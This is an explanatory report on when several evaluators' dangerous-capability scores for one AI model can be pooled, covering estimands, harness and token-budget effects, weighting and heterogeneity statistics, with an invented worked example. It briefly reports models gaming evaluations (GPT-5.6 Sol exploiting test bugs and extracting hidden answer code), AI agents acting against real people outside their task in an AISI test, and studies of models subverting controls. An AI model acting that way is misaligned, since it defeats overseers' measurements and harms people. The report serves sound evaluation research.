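# Combining dangerous-capability evaluations: when several evaluators' scores for one model can be pooled

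## What several evaluators report about one model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would let it, or a person using it, cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a toxic chemical. The evaluator gives the model tasks or questions and scores what it does, usually as the percentage it solves. The tasks vary in form. The company Scale AI worked with the US government's AI testing centre to develop DualChem, a list of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses "cyber ranges", mock computer networks that a model must attack in many steps. AISI estimates that one of them, The Last Ones, would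 take a human expert about 20 hours.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposal for how to report dangerous-capability evaluations, describes them as a key component of AI companies' own safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company policies typically set capability thresholds at which the developer must act, for example by adding protections or holding back a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that it fell short of that threshold.

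Someone deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold may have scores from the developer, a government institute and a few outside groups, with some above the threshold and some below it. Pooling combines these scores into one number, usually by a weighted average. That number would settle which side of the threshold the model falls on. If the scores really do measure the same thing, it would also be more precise than any single score, because it would be based on more tasks.

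### Who tests frontier models in 2026

Developers of frontier models (those with the most advanced capabilities) do much of the testing themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes this of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Developers publish their results in system cards or model reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a typical example, describes the tests the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

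Governments run tests too. Britain's AISI is the most visible public evaluator, although it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations this year after AI agents in one of its tests went outside their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. Its American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its results, so a set of public reports on an American model may lack the US government's score. Nine countries and the European Union also belong to the International Network for Advanced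 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies that works on common methods. Much of the vocabulary below follows *Best Practice*, the network's guide for outside evaluators.

Outside groups also evaluate models. Most are small, and each has a speciality. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology, Irregular tests hacking, and Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-horizon autonomy, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it does accept model access and free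 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

Evaluators work under uneven conditions, which affect their scores. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra but got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A hurried evaluator has less chance to find the prompt or tool that would have made a model succeed, so a low score from a four-day test may be partly due to lack of time.

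The number of reports is likely to grow. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of commitments to AI safety practices. The accord provides for an outside auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

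### Why scores for the same model differ

Two competent evaluators can test the same model without making mistakes and still publish very different figures. Much of the difference comes from how hard each one tried to draw out what the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, training or computing budget. For example, an evaluator might rewrite instructions that the model misread and run the test again. A model's elicitation ceiling is the best performance an evaluator could get from it within stated resources. Some tests aim lower because, as the International Network points out, an evaluator may want to draw out only as much capability as the question requires. The Network also warns against tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score, because the score then partly reflects how well the prompts fit those tasks.

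The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that the same model never completes in a plainer harness. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, the unchanged GPT-5.5 model did better when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session so that the relevant facts stayed available.

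A test's budget is the tokens, attempts, time or money it allows. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI explains that a fixed budget lowers results most on the longest tasks, because models run out of tokens first on those while still getting a full attempt at short ones. A failure on a long task can therefore mean only that the run stopped early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, done with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' cyber capabilities. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks in AISI's study only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. In a separate AISI test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still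 rising at 100 million.

An evaluator may have good reason to set a small token budget. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens on its suite of narrower cyber tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the cap is meant to keep results comparable between models, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate the measure it wants. Capped scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could get out of one.

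Safeguards are refusal training, filters, monitors and other protections on a released system. With its safeguards on, a public chatbot may decline to write an attack program that the same model would write for an evaluator who has them switched off. Deployed behaviour is what the released system does with its safeguards on and its actual users. McCaslin and colleagues note the concern that a developer who publishes only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around them. In their checklist, they therefore ask that every report state which safeguards were active during the test.

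What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. A capability is something a model can do given suitable means and a reason to try. For example, a model that breaks into a practice server on request is capable of breaking into servers of that kind. Propensity is how often a model does something when it could do it but nobody has pushed it to. For example, a model that is supposed to be fixing a program might break into a server to get a password it needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study largely of propensity, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models attempt to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. A model can score high on capability and low on propensity, or it can often attempt things it usually fails at.

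In practice, a model's propensities can affect measurements of its capabilities. When METR (2026) tested the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the score depended heavily on how the cheating attempts were counted.

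### Weighted averages and standard errors

In a weighted average, each score is multiplied by a weight and the products are added up. For $k$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$,

$$\bar{x} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k = 1.$$

If one evaluator reports 30% and another reports 60%, equal weights give a pooled score of 45%, and weights of two thirds and one third give 40%. The formula doesn't determine which weights are better, so the choice has to be justified separately.

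A score also depends partly on luck. An evaluator tests a model on a limited number of tasks, and another set drawn by the same rule would include a few more easy or hard ones and give a slightly different score. The standard error is how far the score would typically fall from its long-run average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times under the same conditions. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a percentage based on a fair number of both successes and failures, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. The International Network advises evaluators to publish a standard error or an interval with their results.

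A standard error says nothing about the differences in harness, budget or scoring that the last few pages of this subject are full of.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it scored cheating attempts. METR measured the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It estimated about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Both of the larger figures lie outside the first interval, although all three come from the same evaluator, model and data. METR regarded none of them as a robust measurement, and based its judgement about the Critical threshold on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

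### Five reports on Model M

Model M and all the figures in the table are invented. Let F be a family of hacking tasks in which a model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Reports A, B, C and D use tasks chosen from F by the same rule. The evaluator for report E instead watched M do ordinary office and programming work in which hacking was possible but nobody had requested it, and counted the sessions in which M attempted it.

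| Report | Conditions | What the evaluator counted | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard harness, 2 million tokens, no safeguards | Tasks solved | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| B | Same conditions as A, other tasks from F | Tasks solved | 46 of 100 | 46% |
| C | Custom harness, 50 million tokens, no safeguards | Tasks solved | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| D | The public product, safeguards on | Tasks solved | 10 of 500 | 2% |
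| E | Ordinary work sessions, hacking possible but not requested | Sessions with an attempt | 3 of 300 | 1% |

The standard error of Report A's score is about 3.5 percentage points, so another 200 tasks under the same conditions could easily have produced 37% or 43%. Sampling error of that size cannot explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

All five scores can still be averaged arithmetically. Equal weights give 31.4%, and weights proportional to the number of tasks or sessions give about 17%, because D and E have the largest samples. Suppose a safety policy requires stronger protections for any model that can solve half of the tasks in F. Either average would put M well below that threshold, while the score in Report C is well above it. Before choosing weights, whoever applies the policy therefore needs to know what each evaluator set out to estimate (the estimand, in statistics) and which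 of the five scores it is valid to average.

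## Writing down what each score estimates

An evaluation's title is a poor guide to its estimand. Suppose two evaluators both publish a score for "laboratory troubleshooting". One asks the model to find errors planted in published protocols, and the other has it help a person whose experiment has just failed. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns that skill at spotting planted errors is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. Batalis would ask of any evaluation what the evaluator measured and which claims that supports. Anyone who pools scores has to answer both questions for each score and then compare the answers, which is much easier with a fixed form.

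### The six fields

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) supplies five fields for the form: the object tested, the population of tasks, the conditions, the outcome scored and the period. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) supplies the sixth, the summary, which is how the evaluator turns many results into one number. Binette and Reiter adapted it from the clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1). That guideline covers, among other things, patients who stop a treatment or take another drug midway, because a trial's result depends on how the statisticians count them. An AI evaluation's result likewise depends on how the evaluator counts runs that crash or in which the model refuses or cheats.

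The object is what the evaluator tested: a bare model, a model with tools, a finished product with filters, or a product whose output a person checks. Reynolds treats these as different objects even when they share a product name. The harness can go under either the object or the conditions, as long as it goes in the same place for every score.

The population is defined by the rule for including tasks in the test. A list of tasks is not enough, because a reader cannot tell from it what other tasks the score applies to. Binette and Reiter show how much the mix of easy and hard questions matters, using two small, older models and a test of following format instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, and Mistral 7b on 80% and 45%. Llama would therefore outscore Mistral by 75% to 71% if three-quarters of the questions were easy, but Mistral would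 outscore Llama by 54% to 49% if three-quarters were hard.

Conditions cover the prompts, harness, tools and budget. The period covers the version of the system as well as the dates, since a developer can change a product without renaming it.

The outcome is what the evaluator counts, including its rule for runs with problems such as crashes or cheating. If ten of the runs in Report A had crashed and the evaluator had dropped them instead of counting them as failures, 80 solved tasks would have given a score of 42% instead of 40%. Rules about cheating can change a result far more, as with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

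The choice of summary statistic can change a score just as much. A model that solves 40% of tasks with one attempt at each might still score 40% when an evaluator counts the best of five attempts, if it solves the same tasks every time and never solves the others. If it instead has a 40% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its best-of-five score is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. A time horizon is a length of time, so it cannot be averaged with percentages.

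Here is the form for the five reports on Model M, with invented dates added.

| Field | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | M, safeguards off | M, safeguards off | M, safeguards off | Public product built on M, safeguards on | M as an office and programming assistant, safeguards unknown |
| Task population | 200 tasks drawn from F | 100 other tasks, same rule | 100 tasks, same rule | 500 tasks, same rule | 300 ordinary work sessions |
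| Conditions | Standard harness, 2 million tokens | Standard harness, 2 million tokens | Custom harness, 50 million tokens | The product's own tools and limits, plain requests | Hacking possible, nobody requests it |
| Outcome | Hidden text retrieved | Hidden text retrieved | Hidden text retrieved | Hidden text retrieved | Any attempt at hacking |
| Period | Release build, early May | Release build, late May | Release build, May | Product on sale in June | Release build, June |
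| Summary | Share of tasks solved, one attempt each | Share of tasks solved, one attempt each | Share of tasks solved, one attempt each | Share of tasks solved, one attempt each | Share of sessions with an attempt |

### Accuracy on fixed tasks and on similar tasks

Reports A and B have no task in common, so their scores of 40% and 46% estimate the same thing only if they describe M's performance on tasks of the kind in F, rather than on the particular tasks each report used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. The US standards agency NIST published the paper as AI 800-3.

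One set of answers serves for both, and the two estimates usually come out about the same. The uncertainty is different. Let $p_i$ be the chance that M solves task $i$ on any one attempt. If the $n$ tasks are fixed, luck enters only through M's inconsistency, because it may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. If the tasks stand for a larger population, luck also enters through the choice of tasks. With one attempt at each task, the standard errors are

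$$\text{fixed tasks: } \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \qquad\qquad \text{similar tasks: } \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of success. Suppose the 200 tasks in Report A consist of 75 that M solves nine times in ten and 125 that it solves one time in ten. On average M solves 80 of them, as in the report. For those 200 tasks the standard error is then 2.1 percentage points, while for F as a whole it is still 3.5.

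Evaluators A and B both estimated accuracy over F, which gives them a common quantity to pool. Benchmark accuracy on A's tasks and on B's tasks are different quantities, and an average of them describes only those 300 tasks. Someone applying a safety policy nearly always wants to know accuracy over F, since real attackers don't restrict themselves to the test's tasks.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. An evaluator who runs M several times on each task can separate M's inconsistency from differences between tasks. For instance, a set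 of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other with questions about logical fallacies. Their results varied less between attempts at the same problem in the table part, but more from one problem to the next.

Evaluators often don't say which accuracy they mean. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, uses accuracy on similar questions in its example, where 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

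### The claim behind the score

Even a complete form does not establish what the evaluator wanted to show. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance separates three claims because each needs a different set-up.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation needs the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and the evaluator should explain why the set-up credibly represents such a user. A controlled comparison, which ranks one system above another, needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either a shared harness or a set of harnesses that the evaluator fixed beforehand. A claim that safeguards are robust needs the strongest credible attack by an adversary with defined resources.

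Report C supports a claim about strong elicitation. Reports A and B are better suited to comparing M with other models that evaluators have run in the same standard harness. Report D's evaluator sent plain requests and never tried to get round the safeguards. OpenAI warns that a test of this sort may support only a narrower claim about safeguards, namely how well they resist simpler prompting.

None of the three claims fits Report E, which concerns propensity. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how outside groups should evaluate propensity or misalignment, partly because a harness that supports longer work may also change a model's unintended behaviour. Anyone who uses Report E therefore has to write a new claim about how often M attempts to hack during ordinary work like that in those 300 sessions.

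### How far one field can move a score

These fields are worth recording because differences in them often change a score by much more than a point or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

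Epoch found that the choice of API provider, the company that hosts the model and answers the evaluator's requests, caused even more variation, especially for open models. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, from The Decoder, reports that in Epoch's tests one open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some rejected requests because of rate limits. In this experiment Epoch retried each question up to three times before counting an error as a wrong answer, which is harsher than its normal practice. In another case a provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), so the model performed the same at all three levels. The provider belongs on the form too, because two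 evaluators who both write "GLM-4.6" under the object could have tested services that behave quite differently.

In a more recent example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The higher score comes from a harness that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. The lower score shows how Astra compares with other models through one minimal interface, and the higher one shows how well it does with the features OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

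The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. At the same setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at max, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high.

For the outcome field, the best evidence is an experiment in which only the scoring changed. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent and can change records in a database. Im ran 90 airline and retail tasks with two models, under four arrangements of safety checks, three times each, which makes 2,160 episodes. Im then scored every episode in four ways:

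- native scoring, which compares the final database with a reference answer
- a language model that reads the transcript and passes or fails the agent
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run twice on the same episode, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed under native scoring (92.3%). By Im's counts, the same agent behaviour had an overall pass rate of about 53% under native scoring and about 96% under the judge.

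Two people labelled 120 of the episodes to check which method was more accurate. Native scoring matched their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of episodes, compared with 58% for the judge, and nearly all of the judge's errors were undeserved passes. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of the labelled episodes. The simple rule caught all 11, while the judge passed them all, with or without the policy document. The main judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but a stronger one still passed 6 of the 11. Im was one of the two labellers and the other worked at the same organisation, so the human labels are not fully independent. The study's lesson for pooling, which doesn't depend on these labels, is that a scoring method can be almost perfectly repeatable and still estimate something different from another method.

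### Testing a mismatch

When two forms differ, the person pooling the scores has to ask whether the difference changes the quantity being estimated. Reynolds puts the burden of proof on whoever pools the results. Unless the entries match, someone must show that the difference is harmless or provide separate evidence that bridges it. The kind of evidence depends on the field.

| Field | Does the difference change the quantity? | Evidence that it does not |
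|---|---|---|
| Object | Is it the same build, from the same provider, with the same safeguards? | Matching version records, or equal results when both objects attempt the same tasks |
| Task population | Would both rules admit the same tasks in the same proportions? | A shared drawing rule, or a similar mix of types and difficulty |
| Conditions | Could the model do something in one set-up that it could not in the other? | Equal results when the model attempts the same tasks in both set-ups |
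| Outcome | Would any run pass under one rule and fail under the other? | Both rules applied to the same saved runs |
| Period | Did the system, or anything it could look up, change between the dates? | A frozen build, or a repeat of some earlier tasks |
| Summary | Would the same results give a different number? | The results for each task, summarised again in the same way |

Differences in outcome and summary are the easiest to fix. If the evaluators kept the transcripts and results for each task, someone can rescore them without running the model again. Differences in object or conditions usually require new runs.

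A and B pass on every field. Their tasks differ but come from F by the same rule, and the gap of a few weeks doesn't matter because the build did not change. C uses a different harness and budget from A and B, and either difference could let M finish tasks that it otherwise would not. D tests a product with filters around M. E differs from A in almost everything, including the outcome. Although both scores are percentages, a tenth more tasks solved is a different sort of change from a tenth more sessions with an attempt.

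Sometimes an argument is enough to show that a difference is harmless. When OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness, it limited the model's working memory to 175,000 tokens, whereas the official limit was 175,000 characters. Those limits are far apart for ordinary English text, but OpenAI argues that nearly all the text in these games consists of grids, in which each character is one token.

Failing to find a difference between scores is weak evidence that there is none. Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting for randomness) for one model on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The spread was not statistically significant, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so a real effect of a few points could easily go undetected. Before treating a difference as small enough to ignore, an evaluator should decide how many points would matter, then show that the confidence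 interval for the difference lies within that limit.

### Bridging experiments

The direct way to compare two set-ups is a bridging experiment, in which a model attempts the same tasks under both evaluators' conditions to show how one score relates to the other. For Reports A and C, someone would draw 100 tasks from F and have M attempt each twice, once with A's harness and budget and once with C's. Suppose M solves 38 tasks both times, 29 only under C's conditions, 3 only under A's, and 30 neither time. It then scores 67% under C's conditions and 41% under A's.

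Because both runs use the same tasks, differences in difficulty between task sets drop out. Only the tasks on which the runs disagree affect the comparison. If $b$ tasks go one way and $c$ the other out of $n$, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 29$ and $c = 3$, the difference is 26 points and its standard error is about 5. With separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been nearly 7. The difference is too large to treat A and C as estimates of one quantity, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the harness and how much from the extra tokens. Separating the two effects would require running M on the tasks with each harness at each token budget, which takes four runs instead of two.

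Showing that two set-ups are equivalent takes more tasks than showing that they differ. Suppose a gap of up to 3 points is acceptable, which limits the standard error to 1.5 points. If a model's chance of solving each task is either 90% or 10%, two runs under identical conditions will give different results on 18% of tasks. At that rate, the experiment needs at least 800 tasks.

OpenAI and METR have both published bridges. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two harnesses on the benchmark's public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so its experiment has the same limitation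 as the two-run bridge between A and C. OpenAI also has an interest in the higher score, although ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a difference in the same direction. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to different testing software, it took the more thorough approach of evaluating models again under the new set-up, so that readers could see how old and new scores compare.

A bridge holds for the model and conditions it was built on. ARC Prize's results for Astra give six bridges between the same two harnesses, one for each level of reasoning effort. The gap between their scores is 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort. Adding the max-effort gap to the low-effort score of 17.5% would have predicted about 54% on the other harness, but the actual score was 98.0%.

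### When a field is blank

Evaluators leave fields blank for good and bad reasons. ISED advises them to withhold test sets that might leak into the training data of later models, methods for getting around safeguards, and questions that contain dangerous information. An evaluator who cannot publish the tasks can still fill in the form by describing how they were written, selected and checked, and the population field needs only the rule that defines the population. ISED also suggests that governments and other trusted bodies may receive details that the public does not, so the first step when a field is blank is to ask the evaluator.

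If the evaluator doesn't answer, the scores are a poor guide to the missing detail, because evaluations that measure different quantities can produce similar scores. Imagine that Report B had not given a token budget. Its score of 46% is close to Report A's 40%, but that wouldn't show that B also allowed 2 million tokens. B might have allowed 10 million and drawn a harder set of tasks, and the model could still have scored 46%.

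Reynolds would mark a link between two results as supported, defeated or unresolved. A blank that could matter should be marked "unresolved", and the person pooling can then work out what each plausible answer would imply. For Report E, nobody knows whether the safeguards were on. If they were off, 1% is the rate at which M itself attempts to hack in such sessions. If they were on, filters may have stopped some attempts before the evaluator could count them, and M's own rate could be higher. The 1% is therefore only a lower estimate of M's rate without safeguards, and should be labelled that way wherever it appears. A blank that could not change the quantity, such as the exact week in May when an evaluator tested a frozen build, needs only a note.

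## Averaging scores that estimate the same quantity

Reports A and B, with scores of 40% and 46%, match on all six fields of the form, so a weighted average of their scores should be a better estimate than either score alone.

AI evaluators have no settled method for this step. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman), a blog post from the US government's AI testing centre, lists how to combine the results of different evaluations among the field's open questions. The methods below come from older fields. Medical researchers use meta-analysis to combine the results of separate trials, and metrologists (scientists of measurement) combine results from separate laboratories.

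### What has to be true

Pooling works under three conditions. Every score must estimate the same quantity, which the form checks. The scores must be centred on that quantity, so that their errors would average zero if the evaluators repeated their tests many times. And whoever pools the scores must know how far the errors depend on each other, because two scores that tend to err in the same direction provide less information than two with independent errors.

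Arithmetic cannot verify the second condition. If both evaluators' graders accepted some runs that had failed, both scores would be too high, and so would any average of them. In *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, a guide to combining results from national measurement institutes, Possolo, Koepke and colleagues (2021) point out that no statistical procedure can detect such a shared bias from the results alone. They want confidence in the methods to come from elsewhere, such as a laboratory's performance in earlier comparisons. The outcome that A and B grade offers some reassurance, because M either retrieved the hidden text or did not, which leaves a grader little room for error.

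### Inverse-variance weights

Suppose for now that the errors in A and B are independent. The variance of a score is the square of its standard error $\sigma_i$, and the variance of a weighted average of independent scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2.$$

The best weights are those that make this as small as possible. Imagine moving a tiny amount of weight $\delta$ from score $j$ to score $i$. The variance changes by about $2\delta(w_i\sigma_i^2 - w_j\sigma_j^2)$. Unless the bracket is zero, a move in one direction or the other would lower the variance, so at the minimum $w_i\sigma_i^2$ must be the same for every score. Each weight is therefore proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$:

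$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad SE(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}}.$$

Report A has a standard error of 3.5 points, and Report B, with half as many tasks, has one of 5.0. The formula gives A 67% of the weight and B 33%. The pooled score is 42.0%, with a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about 36% to 48%. B's interval runs from 36% to 56%, which leaves open whether M solves half of F under these conditions, but the pooled score makes that unlikely. The extra tasks matter more than the exact weights, since equal weights would have given 43.0% with a standard error of 3.0.

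The standard errors have to be for the quantity the average is meant to estimate, here accuracy over F. If evaluator A had reported the standard error for its 200 fixed tasks, which was 2.1 points in the earlier example, A would have wrongly received 85% of the weight.

If a model solves none of 50 tasks, the calculated standard error is zero, and the formula would give that report infinite weight. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, part of the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, warn that estimated standard errors may be poor when events are rare or studies are small. When every evaluator has given each task one attempt under the same conditions, adding up the counts is simpler. Across A and B, the model solved 126 of 300 tasks, which is also 42.0%.

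The formula includes no check that the scores estimate the same quantity. It gives 2.9% for all five reports on M, with a standard error of 0.4 points, because D and E have very small standard errors and so get 97% of the weight. Possolo and colleagues make it a principle that no result should dominate a consensus merely because its stated uncertainty is much smaller than the others'.

### Errors that move together

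The standard error of 2.8 points depends on A and B having independent errors. A correlation $r$ measures how far two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always match. Take $n$ scores with the same variance $s^2$ and the same correlation between each pair. The sum of their errors contains $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

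$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}.$$

For scores that each have a standard error of 4 points, the mean has these standard errors:

| Correlation between errors | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Limit as evaluators are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three evaluators' scores lowers the standard error from 4 points to 3.4. With independent errors, it would fall to 2.3. The three are therefore worth about 1.4 independent evaluators, and adding seven more would lower the standard error only to 3.2.

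Shared tasks can easily produce a correlation that high. Suppose three evaluators all run M on the same 150 tasks from F, and M has a 90% chance of solving three-eighths of them and a 10% chance of solving the rest. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points as an estimate of accuracy over F. Part of that error comes from M's inconsistency, which varies between evaluators and averages out. The rest comes from which tasks were chosen and is identical for all three. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, of which 0.15 comes from differences between tasks in M's chance of success, so the correlation is $0.15/0.24$, or just over 0.6.

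A shared harness or grader has a similar effect even when the tasks differ. If a fault in the standard harness ended some runs early, A and B would both underestimate M's performance in a working one. Two evaluators who both used the language-model judge from the customer-service experiment would agree closely, and averaging their scores would not correct for the judge's undeserved passes. Reynolds lists model lineage as another cause, and notes that thirty-two comparisons among related models on shared benchmarks are not thirty-two independent replications.

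A statistician cannot estimate the correlation between the errors in two published scores from the scores alone. If the evaluators shared tasks and release results for each task, a statistician can estimate how much of the error is common. Otherwise, whoever pools the scores has to try several plausible values for the correlation. A and B share a harness but no tasks. If the correlation were 0.6, their weighted average would have a standard error of 3.6 points, slightly larger than that of A's score alone.

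### Cochran's Q and the random-effects model

Most meta-analysts check whether scores differ by more than sampling error would explain. The usual test is Cochran's $Q$, which adds up each score's squared distance from the inverse-variance average, measured in units of that score's own standard error:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If $k$ independent scores differ only through sampling error, $Q$ averages about $k-1$. For A and B, $Q$ is about 1.0, almost exactly the value expected from sampling error alone.

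Adding Report C brings the inverse-variance average of the three reports to 49.0%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. $Q$ rises to about 23.7, when chance alone would give about 2. A value that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 sets of reports. The 95% interval around the average runs from 44% to 54%, which excludes both A's 40% and C's 68%. Deeks and colleagues warn that in such cases the average may be an effect that does not exist in any population, and the interval around it is meaningless.

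A related statistic, $I^2$, is the share of the variation between scores that comes from heterogeneity (differences beyond sampling error):

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q},$$

with negative values counted as zero. It is zero for A and B and about 92% once C joins them. In the rough guide that Deeks and colleagues offer for medical trials, anything from 75% upwards is considerable heterogeneity, though they caution against fixed thresholds. One reason for caution is that $I^2$ depends on the size of the tests as well as on how far apart the scores are. If all three evaluators had used a tenth as many tasks and got roughly the same percentages, $Q$ would have been about 2.4 and $I^2$ about 16%, with the same 28-point gap between A and C.

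The random-effects model is the standard way to average scores that disagree. It treats each score as the sum of three parts,

$$x_i = \mu + \lambda_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\lambda_i$ is the effect of evaluator $i$'s particular way of testing and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error. The evaluator effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\tau$. A common estimate of $\tau$, the DerSimonian–Laird method, comes from how far $Q$ exceeds its expected value. With $a_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$,

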